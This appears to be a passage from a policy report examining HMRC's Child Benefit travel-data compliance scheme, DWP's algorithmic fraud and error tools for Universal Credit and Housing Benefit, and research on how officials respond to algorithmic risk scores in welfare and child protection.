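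By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. When the NAO asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to this small sum and the low number of complaints. But the sum is a poor measure of the harm, because compensation went to people who could show financial loss or distress, and HMRC said that payments mostly followed complaints. Fewer than 1 in 250 of the eligible people received anything.

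### How unanswered letters became ineligible claims

The table combines the monthly figures in Marks's September 2026 letter with the numbers HMRC gave at the time.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Eligible, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 3,673 |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 14,994 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 17,048 |
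| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 13,700 |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | |

By the end of December, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in only about 8% of the cases it had closed. Over the next two months, it closed about 9,500 more cases and found the claimant ineligible in about 8,600 of them, or 91%.

The timing suggests that most of them were default findings. HMRC stopped the benefit of people who did not reply. In November it had written to those who had not yet replied and given them another four weeks, so many of the extended deadlines would have passed by the end of December. Marks told the Treasury Committee on 13 January that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimants had not answered letters or calls. HMRC "deemed" these people "to have left the country".

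Probably more than half of the ineligible cases were decided by default, because the person did not reply. Neither HMRC's table nor the NAO's separates these people from those whose evidence showed that they had moved. If all 5,600 of the people Marks described were found ineligible, they made up 58% of the February total. The share decided by default could be nearer 90%, because HMRC later established that about 10,000 cases had been open at the end of December, and many of the others may also have gone unanswered.

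As in California, a failure to respond is better evidence against a claimant here than it was in Michigan. Families still in Britain would probably notice that their Child Benefit had stopped, and from late October they could get it back with a phone call, whereas families who had emigrated wouldn't see a letter sent to their old address. So most people who never got in touch may well have left the country.

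By late July, HMRC had confirmed the eligibility of about 1,600 people whose cases were open at the end of December or whom it had already found ineligible by then. The ineligible total fell by about 300 between February and July as some people successfully asked HMRC to reconsider. Others may have given up because they had trouble with the long form or with English. People found ineligible can lose their future payments, and HMRC may also try to recover what it has already paid them.

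HMRC may also have wrongly cleared some people who were living abroad. It restored some people's benefit on the basis of a phone call, and it believes this is why it found a smaller share of claimants ineligible than in the pilot. The NAO agreed that the phone calls had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

### Why 71% became 60%

At the January hearing, Marks said HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the 23,794 people (71%) as eligible and had so far found 1,109 (just under 5%) ineligible, though he expected the final figure to be between 30% and 50%. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, called this "a lot of pain to have gone through".

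The 71% was wrong because HMRC had counted people whose cases it had assessed at the start but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter HMRC sent in March. These people had not lost any payments. Without them, about 12,800 people, or 54%, had been confirmed as eligible by the end of December. The number of unsettled cases rose from 5,600 to about 10,000. As HMRC confirmed more people, the share found eligible rose to 58% by the end of February and about 60% by late July.

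The same review more than doubled the count of Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry, from 346 to about 800.

In the March letter, Marks wrote that the corrected figures showed the scheme had been "more effective in removing error and fraud" than earlier ones suggested. HMRC had wrongly suspended fewer people than it told MPs in January, but the correction also lowered the December figure for ineligible claims from 1,109 to about 1,000. The number of ineligible claims found rose to 9,600 afterwards, when HMRC closed the remaining cases.

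The Public Accounts Committee still used the old figure in *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, a page that asked for evidence by July 2026. It said that HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70% of the initial cases.

### The process since March 2026

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different order of steps:

1. Staff check payroll records before contacting anyone. They also remove people who travelled from Northern Ireland through Ireland, people whose child was born after the absence, people who had opted out of receiving payments, and people HMRC knows are eligible under an international agreement.
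2. HMRC writes to those who remain and gives them a month to reply. Their payments continue.
3. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month.
4. If they still don't reply, HMRC ends the benefit and works out any overpayment debt. They can ask it to reconsider.

The matching now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, so fewer people should appear to have stayed abroad. The first form has 15 questions, and most people need to answer only some of them. HMRC sends the long form only to people whose first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may cover them. It still asks for travel documents and bank statements, but no longer for letters from schools and doctors. Since April, people have been able to send their evidence online.

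Under this process, HMRC would have found Orla's wages and left her alone. A self-employed parent who made the same journey from Liverpool would get a letter but keep her benefit while she answered it. Someone who never saw either letter could still lose the benefit by default, though HMRC followed up with calls and texts in the early months to reduce that risk.

HMRC opened 50 new enquiries a week at first, with a separate team checking every case, and raised the weekly number to 100 from the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably. It has since made the process part of its normal work.

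Marks reported that HMRC had closed about 650 of these cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 2025 rate includes people whom a payroll check would have removed beforehand. Without the 5,327 people cleared that way, the 2025 rate is also about 50%. The new rate may still rise, because about 3,450 of the new cases were open in July, and in 2025 HMRC closed cases much later when people didn't reply.

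Eligible people who reply on time no longer lose any payments, which is the clearest improvement. HMRC could have done this in the pilot at little cost. Giving a one-child family an extra month before suspension costs about £117 if the family has left, and HMRC can try to recover the money.

### HMRC's defence and the remaining scrutiny

HMRC argues that the scheme finds a kind of error it used to miss, and the results support this. Even in the badly run rollout, HMRC found 39% of the people it investigated ineligible, while overpayments make up about 2% of Child Benefit spending. Marks stressed that HMRC corrected the process within two to four weeks of noticing the problems. The National Audit Office accepted that the travel data were useful and urged HMRC not to give up on new methods because of this experience.

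The savings are less certain. HMRC says the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, based on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. A family with one child receives about £1,400 a year, so the figure must include several years of payments for a typical claim. HMRC also counts every default finding as a saving. If some of those families were still in Britain, HMRC has withheld money it owed them and recorded it as prevented fraud or error.

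HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, about £14 for every pound it spent. Marks now expects the total to be lower and has proposed searching for absences over a longer period to make up some of the difference. HMRC did this by accident in the 2025 rollout, but this time it plans to exclude absences from before the family's claim and to avoid investigating people again for the same absence.

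Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, called the rollout "poorly managed" but the method promising, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, opened its own inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July 2026. It does not appear to have published a report by early December.

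## Britain: Universal Credit reviews chosen by risk, 2021–2026

HMRC's travel-data scheme stopped payments first and looked for evidence afterwards. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also picks out claims that seem likely to be wrong, but its staff normally look at a claim before deciding whether to stop paying it. People can still lose their income without being found to have claimed wrongly, usually because they did not send documents in time.

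DWP uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and another algorithm to rank Housing Benefit claims for local councils to check. It uses a set of simpler rules to pick cases for Targeted Case Review, a programme that had covered 1.15 million Universal Credit claims by March 2025.

### Advance payments

People who need money before their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. DWP used to meet every applicant in person before paying an advance. It then allowed online applications, and in the first year and a half there were about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98–147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP then began trialling a model to spot fraudulent advance requests. Campaigners found the first confirmation of the model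 in the department's 2021–22 accounts (Public Law Project, *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*).

The model has been in live use since May 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), analysts trained it on past claims to estimate how likely each new request is to be fraudulent. If the score is above a set threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who approves or refuses it.

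The caseworker doesn't see the score and doesn't know whether the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so staff can't assume every request in the queue is suspicious. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its official public record of the tool, a person whose request is refused can appeal or apply again, and the main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

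This design is much safer than Michigan's or HMRC's. In 2024–25, the median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was one day. However, *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, says it is unclear whether flagged people know that a model picked them. If they don't know, they can't challenge the selection.

### The fairness analyses

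In February 2024 DWP examined whether the model treated groups differently. It found "statistically significant" differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what happened to them next. It did not examine race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law, but DWP had blacked out which age groups and nationalities fared worse, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP concluded it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a person always makes the decision.

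DWP's later analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gave figures for 2024–25. In the table, 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that staff refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
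| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The evidence of a fault is strongest for older people. The model flagged those aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35–44, yet its flags were right much less often. (For people aged 66 and over the first figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The nationality result is harder to interpret. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as accurate as flags on UK nationals, so the model could have been correctly finding more fraud among non-UK nationals' requests. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request may resemble honest ones from a particular group. But if the flags were equally accurate, the share of non-UK applicants who went through a needless check was also more than twice as high. Amsterdam faced the same conflict between measures of fairness.

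The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model and took no further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was assured by confidential DWP data that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't explain the gap. The Dutch student grants agency didn't use nationality either, and its criteria still singled out students with a migration background.

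The analysis also counts every refusal as a correct flag, and DWP feeds the outcomes back into the model, so caseworkers' mistaken refusals can end up in its training data.

### How well the advances model works

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, which it describes as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP presumably drew the same fraction of each group or weighted the results. In an unweighted sample with half of each, the fraud rate among high-risk requests could be at most twice the overall rate, even if there were no fraud among the low-risk requests.

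The published figures are ratios, so they don't give the model's precision, but a rough upper estimate is possible. DWP thinks fraud and error took between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, matching the top of that range, about 22% of the requests flagged by a model 2.9 times better than chance would be fraudulent.

The National Audit Office put the model's savings at £4.4 million over three years, about 0.1% of what DWP says it saved from all its counter-fraud work in that period. The savings came from about 7,000 refused requests, according to Trendall. DWP can't say what the model cost to build and run. Estimated advances fraud fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but DWP's most senior official told MPs that the department's other controls had prevented far more of it than the model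 had.

DWP promised to retrain the model. In July 2026, the department sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The figures above predate that assessment.

### The 200,000 people "wrongly flagged"

A widely repeated claim that DWP wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people is about Housing Benefit, not the advances model. Local councils administer Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent.

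Every year, DWP uses an algorithm to score more than two million Housing Benefit claims and sends councils the 400,000 rated most likely to be wrong. Councils must review nearly all of these claims. They write to the claimant asking for documents, usually within a month, and can suspend and then cancel the benefit if the documents don't arrive. Big Brother Watch found that thousands of people had lost benefit this way.

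In DWP's pilot, 68% of the high-risk claims involved an overpayment, but only 34% of the reviews councils later carried out led to any change in payment. Over three years, reviews found that almost 380,000 people were receiving the right amount, which implies about 576,000 reviews in total. At the pilot's rate, about 184,000 of those would have found nothing wrong, roughly 200,000 fewer than actually did.

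The 200,000 is therefore the excess over DWP's forecast. *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) gives 200,000 as the number of people DWP wrongly flagged for possible fraud or error, which understates the total by nearly half. "Wrongly" means only that the review did not change the person's payment, and DWP had not accused all of these people of fraud.

Qian also cites an inquiry by the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, which found no evidence that algorithms had caused benefit claimants undue harm or financial loss. A person who sends the documents on time and keeps the same payment may lose no money, but people who don't reply are at greater risk.

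### What happens in a Targeted Case Review

Grace, a hypothetical Universal Credit claimant in Leeds, looks after £20,000 that belongs to her mother, who has moved into a care home. The money is in an account in Grace's name. People with more than £16,000 of their own savings normally can't get Universal Credit.

DWP chooses most cases for review using rules that flag behaviour or circumstances linked to errors, and picks some at random. When Grace's claim comes up, an agent first checks it for signs that she might need extra help. The agent then messages her through her online Universal Credit account to ask for evidence, such as bank statements and proof of her rent.

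Grace has two weeks to upload it. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her Universal Credit, although nobody has yet found anything wrong with her claim. Agents can send reminders. DWP told the National Audit Office that it considers all available information before suspending a more vulnerable claimant.

If she does reply, an agent studies the documents and interviews her by telephone, when she can explain whose money it is. If DWP accepts her explanation, it closes the review. If it doesn't, it can decide that she was not entitled to the benefit and record an overpayment debt. An agent who suspects that she hid the money on purpose can refer her to DWP's counter-fraud team.

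Agents completed about one review each per working day in 2024–25, which suggests they looked at the evidence. Since September 2024 some have worked for TP, an outsourcing company formerly called Teleperformance. TP's staff can't decide whether someone is entitled to benefit, so they pass those decisions to DWP.

About 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% DWP had expected. With 924,000 reviews that year, roughly 740,000 found nothing to correct. DWP also found errors in 24% of a random sample of Universal Credit claims checked for its fraud statistics, but those statistics count any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews aim to find larger ones, so the two rates are not directly comparable. DWP said in its equality assessment that targeting raised the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points, and used this gain to justify reviewing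 people with some protected characteristics more often than others.

### Claimants' experiences

The most detailed research on the reviews comes from York, where the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School and the Welfare Benefits Unit, a charity that trains advisers, studied them for two years. In September 2026 they published *Millions Reviewed*, a report on making the process fairer (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). A related article, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review, which can show how the process goes wrong but are too few to show how often. It concludes that the programme raises significant questions about fair process, especially given the failures of similar schemes abroad.

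Organisations that advise claimants told the National Audit Office that reviews require a lot of paperwork, and questioned whether DWP needs all of it. They also doubted that vulnerable people could easily get help or choose another way to communicate.

Jane (not her real name), a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, had a history of suicidal thoughts that DWP knew about. DWP reviewed her claim from August 2024 to July 2025. It told her to repay nearly £2,000 after looking at her income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints about the department, later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the charges, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026).

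DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it began another within three. It apologised when she complained, then restarted that review in March 2026. In November it opened another, less than six months after the last one had ended. Her doctor had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk. The examiner upheld a second complaint in November, and DWP told her she would face no further reviews.

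It isn't known why DWP kept choosing Jane. But if a rule picks out an unusual circumstance such as income from a lodger, the same person will keep matching it after a review has settled the question, unless DWP sets the system to exclude her.

### A live test, and the word "directly"

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals DWP had upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave none of these figures and replied that DWP did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

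Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. This is probably the model DWP was developing a year earlier to help find errors in Universal Credit claims. DWP said staff would make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a payment is correct and is not a fraud investigation. If the new model picked out Grace's claim, the claim would go to a review agent, and only that agent could refer her to the counter-fraud team. Similarly, the advances model sends requests to a caseworker, not an investigator.

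The minister's answer is accurate but leaves out most of what Spencer wanted to know. A model can start the process that ends in a fraud investigation, even though a member of staff makes the final referral. Grace would have to find her bank statements, attend an interview and risk suspension even if no one suspected her of fraud. DWP could have given some figures for the advances model, since it had already told MPs about the 7,000 refusals and published its analysis by age and nationality.

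The agent's involvement must be meaningful enough to satisfy the law. What the agent learns about the selection also matters for the claimant. DWP hides the score from staff who handle advances, and doing the same for reviews would stop a high score from influencing the interview. The randomly chosen reviews give DWP a good way to test the new model.

### What the 2025 Act adds

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in late 2025, gives DWP a new source of flags and new ways to collect debts.

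DWP could already demand information from a bank, but only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person of fraud. Under the Act, DWP can require banks to identify accounts that suggest a claimant may not qualify, even if it doesn't suspect anyone. Banks don't hand over full statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026).

A check for savings above £16,000 would flag Grace. The balance would be correct, but the bank could not know that the money was her mother's, so DWP could resolve the flag fairly easily by asking her about it while her payments continue. If DWP suspended the benefit first, as HMRC did when it relied on travel records, she would have to prove her case with no income.

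DWP could already recover debts from people's benefits or from wages paid through PAYE, but it needed a court order for anyone else. The Act lets it take money directly from those people's bank accounts without one. If that fails, in the most serious cases DWP can ask a court to suspend the person's driving licence, provided the court is satisfied that they can afford to pay.

These powers are aimed at people who could repay but refuse to. DWP could also use them against someone who lost her benefit after missing a review message and then became self-employed. If DWP had recorded a debt against her, it could take the money from her account even though no court had examined whether she owed it.

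An earlier bill with a broader version of the bank checks fell in 2024, though Parliament had not rejected it outright. The new law limits more tightly what banks can share, and it requires a code of practice and an independent person to review how DWP uses the power. The Information Commissioner welcomed these changes but still wanted the code to be clearer that banks should share only the minimum needed. Trained DWP investigators will also be able to search premises and seize evidence in cases of serious organised fraud, but only with a warrant.

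DWP planned to use the powers in stages, with bank checks from 2026. In its impact assessment, the department counted the costs of the recovery powers from 2025–26 and those of the search powers from 2027–28. These are planning dates and don't establish that each power is already in legal force.

The Act also extends administrative penalties, which DWP can offer instead of prosecution in clear cases of fraud. Each penalty is 50% of the overpayment, up to £5,000. DWP recently found that it had wrongly imposed some penalties and began repaying them. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* put the total at between £68,950 and £985,000, based on the smallest and largest possible penalties. That range implies 197 cases. DWP has since retrained its criminal investigators and brought in more independent senior staff to make these decisions.

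### The department's case and the replies

DWP argues that its approach is working. Greenwood told Parliament that fraud had fallen to 2.2% of benefit spending, from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, and that the department planned to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 8.5% in 2025–26, the lowest rate since the benefit's full rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP also argues that checking every claim in full would delay payments to everyone.

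It is hard to say how much the reviews contributed to the fall in overpayments. DWP had suspended some of its normal checks during the pandemic, and restoring them would have reduced overpayments anyway. By March 2025, Targeted Case Review had cost about £358 million and saved an estimated £581 million. DWP hopes to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. Its savings figures include estimates of future overpayments prevented, and its method also accounts for people who seem to have closed their claims because of a check, some of whom may have been entitled to the money.

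The Public Accounts Committee has pressed DWP on machine learning for years. It found that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP had refused to publish its fairness results, saying they would help fraudsters, and released detailed figures only in July 2025. Even then, age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International argued in evidence to the committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the advances model was proportionate, given how little it saves.

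In its February 2026 report on benefit fraud and error, the committee said it expected DWP to take its own mistakes as seriously as fraud and claimant error. These official errors led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26. In June the committee's chair wrote to senior officials about the government's response to its work on data analytics in fraud and error.

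Better use of data could prevent some of these mistakes without scoring anyone. In 2025–26, DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million because it did not account for claimants' income from other benefits. It classed some of this as claimant error, although its own records showed which benefits those people were receiving. The National Audit Office has objected to that classification since 2018–19.

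## Experiments and field studies of how officials use scores

When DWP says that staff make the final decisions, it assumes they will notice and reject mistaken flags. Experiments give little support to the claim, often made by critics, that officials generally defer to machines. In field studies, officials in some offices almost never overrule the computer, while those in others do so routinely.

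Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. An official might record an overpayment because the computer flagged one, even though payslips in the file contradict it, or miss a false claim because the computer did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype.

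### What an override rate can show

Studies often report what share of the machine's results officials reject, but the right share depends on the machine's accuracy. The invented agency at the start of this report produced 6,300 flags, of which only 1,400 were on wrong claims. A perfect reviewer would reject the other 4,900, or 78%. If the agency's staff rejected only 10%, they would confirm thousands of flags on correct claims.

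A high override rate isn't enough either. A reviewer who rejected 78% of the flags at random would look as independent, but 78% of the people she acted against would have made correct claims. A much better reviewer might accept 80% of the true flags and only 10% of the false ones. She would act against 1,120 people with wrong claims and 490 with correct ones, so 30% of her findings would still be mistaken.

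### Experiments with civil servants, police officers and cadets

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the prediction was no more persuasive when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to the expert.

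This design tests whether people trust a machine more than a person, but it can't rule out that they trust both too much. An official who accepts whatever advice is in the file would show no automation bias here and still be a poor safeguard against false flags.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both kinds of advice, with no significant difference between the two.

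The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that the recent childcare benefit affair had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

Police officers in another Dutch experiment used a mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), they trusted and followed its advice when it matched their professional intuition. A fraud officer with the same habit would reject a flag on a claimant she found believable. But if she already distrusted the claimant, she might treat the score as confirmation.

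*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. The 9% is 143 people out of the whole public sample, so if some of that sample received correct advice, the rate among those who received incorrect advice was higher.

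Experiments like these usually leave out the backlog, the targets and the supervisor who may question an override.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview. About 30% of people got the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and job centres offered them little. They could not appeal against the profile, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

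The government originally meant the profile to be advice, and clerks could change it. They did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Clerks left profiles unchanged mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The clerks were not convinced that the algorithm was right. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found staff who criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to overrule it.

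Some clerks worked around the system instead of openly correcting it, so the 1% understates their influence on the results. They could do this during the interview, for example when they had to fit each person's main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) note in a review of earlier research that child protection workers also change what they enter to correct a tool's output.

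The override rate suggests that the clerks' formal power to override a profile made little visible difference, but it doesn't measure how many errors they let through, because nobody has established how many of the profiles were wrong. Offices also used the same software differently. In many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. The government decided to scrap the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018.

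### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted chance of care is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but a screener can still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

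For a time, a fault fed wrong information into the model, often zeros where a family had a record. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The data covered 11,802 calls, from before and after the launch, in which the screener had a real choice.

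| Calls after the launch | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls | about 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners paid attention to the tool. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But they rejected about a third of the mandatory labels they saw, even though each rejection needed approval.

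Officials were best at catching scores that were too low. When they sent families with these scores for investigation, social workers often agreed that the family needed help. In the 11–15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high, and clearly caught them only in the top range. When the fault wrongly produced a mandatory label, they still sent 57% of the families for investigation. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, and some of the families' real scores may have been just below the cut-off. But this less encouraging result is the more relevant one for fraud control, because a fraud score that is too high can harm an honest claimant.

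The study also measures errors against the score the model would have given with correct data, and that score could itself be wrong about a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners caught errors mainly because they could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and screeners hired later might rely on it more. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes other research in which screeners knew little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable, which may have given them more reason to check its scores.

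### How far child protection resembles fraud control

Allegheny's screeners are in a similar position to the officials who chose people for inspection in Rotterdam. Both jobs involve using government records to decide whom to investigate, and those records contain more information about people who have relied on public services. A needless investigation is intrusive in either case.

But a screener has just heard someone describe a particular family, so she has evidence the score doesn't contain, while a fraud officer may have only the flag. If she misses real danger, a child may be badly hurt, so she also has a strong reason to investigate despite a low score. This could explain part of the lopsided result in Allegheny.

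How officials respond to a score may also depend on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with a checkable answer, such as diagnosing a disease, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of what people will do. Allegheny's tool predicts the future, while a fraud officer usually asks about the past, such as whether a claimant worked in March. If the same pattern holds here, fraud officers may be more inclined than screeners to defer to the score, although they also have a better chance of finding the answer if they look.

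### Trials and recordings from American child protection, 2024–2026

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of risk scores in child protection, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score alongside the usual records made more foster-care placements and provided more services for the children at highest predicted risk. Their decisions on lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had widened.

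Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether workers who allocate investigations had access to an algorithm. With access, child injuries fell by 29%, and Black children came under less surveillance. Workers also got better at choosing children at greater risk of harm, regardless of what the algorithm predicted, because they looked more carefully at other information that the tool had drawn to their attention. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

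For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers in Douglas County discussing their cases. They found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on old data or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to fit it.

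This could be why such tools sometimes have small effects. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that using risk tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment cases by only about 1%.

The child protection workers paid most attention to the highest scores and neglected middling ones. This is little reassurance for benefit claimants, because a fraud system normally sends staff only the highest-ranked cases.

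### Poor judgement or poor working conditions

An official might accept a false flag for two main reasons. She might trust the machine too much and so misjudge the evidence, or she might doubt the flag but lack the time, records or freedom to reject it. These problems need different remedies, since training won't help an official who lacks the payslips needed to check a flag.

There is some evidence that people judge automated output poorly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and told to verify a system's output. He also cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

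The evidence suggests that benefit officials let false flags through mainly because of their working conditions. The Dutch experiments found no special deference to algorithms, and Polish clerks accepted profiles from a system they disliked. Allegheny's screeners had good records to consult and rejected many high-risk labels, whereas HMRC's temporary staff suspended payments by hand without checking payroll records.

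*How Context Matters* (2025), another study of the Polish job centres, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff can oversee a system: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

This conclusion is tentative because it rests on comparing offices that differ in many ways. The two explanations also overlap, because time pressure and complicated tasks can make people rely more on a machine, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the investigators trusted the computer or had no practical way to contradict it.

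### Explanations, delayed scores and written reasons

Agencies often promise to explain a score to the official who uses it. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on trust in the advice. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. He also cites one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors.

Explaining why a score is high doesn't establish whether the claim is valid. If a reviewer learns that a parent scored highly because she lives far from the nursery, he still doesn't know whether she paid her fees. The Allegheny tool showed no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but it might also have led screeners to stop opening the original records.

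Delaying the score looks more promising. Green cites two experiments in which results improved when people were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's suggestion, though neither involved benefits staff. For advance payments, DWP doesn't show caseworkers the score at all.

Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for an override. Green lists both as measures that researchers still need to evaluate. In Allegheny, the share of highest-risk calls that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced both the score and the approval rule, so the rise doesn't show how much either contributed. If staff must justify rejecting a flag but can accept one with a click, the rule encourages them to accept it. A fraud office could instead require staff to give a reason, with evidence, before acting on a flag.

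The evidence for lowering caseloads is indirect. The Polish clerks' lack of time and the research on time pressure make a benefit likely, but they don't show how large it would be.

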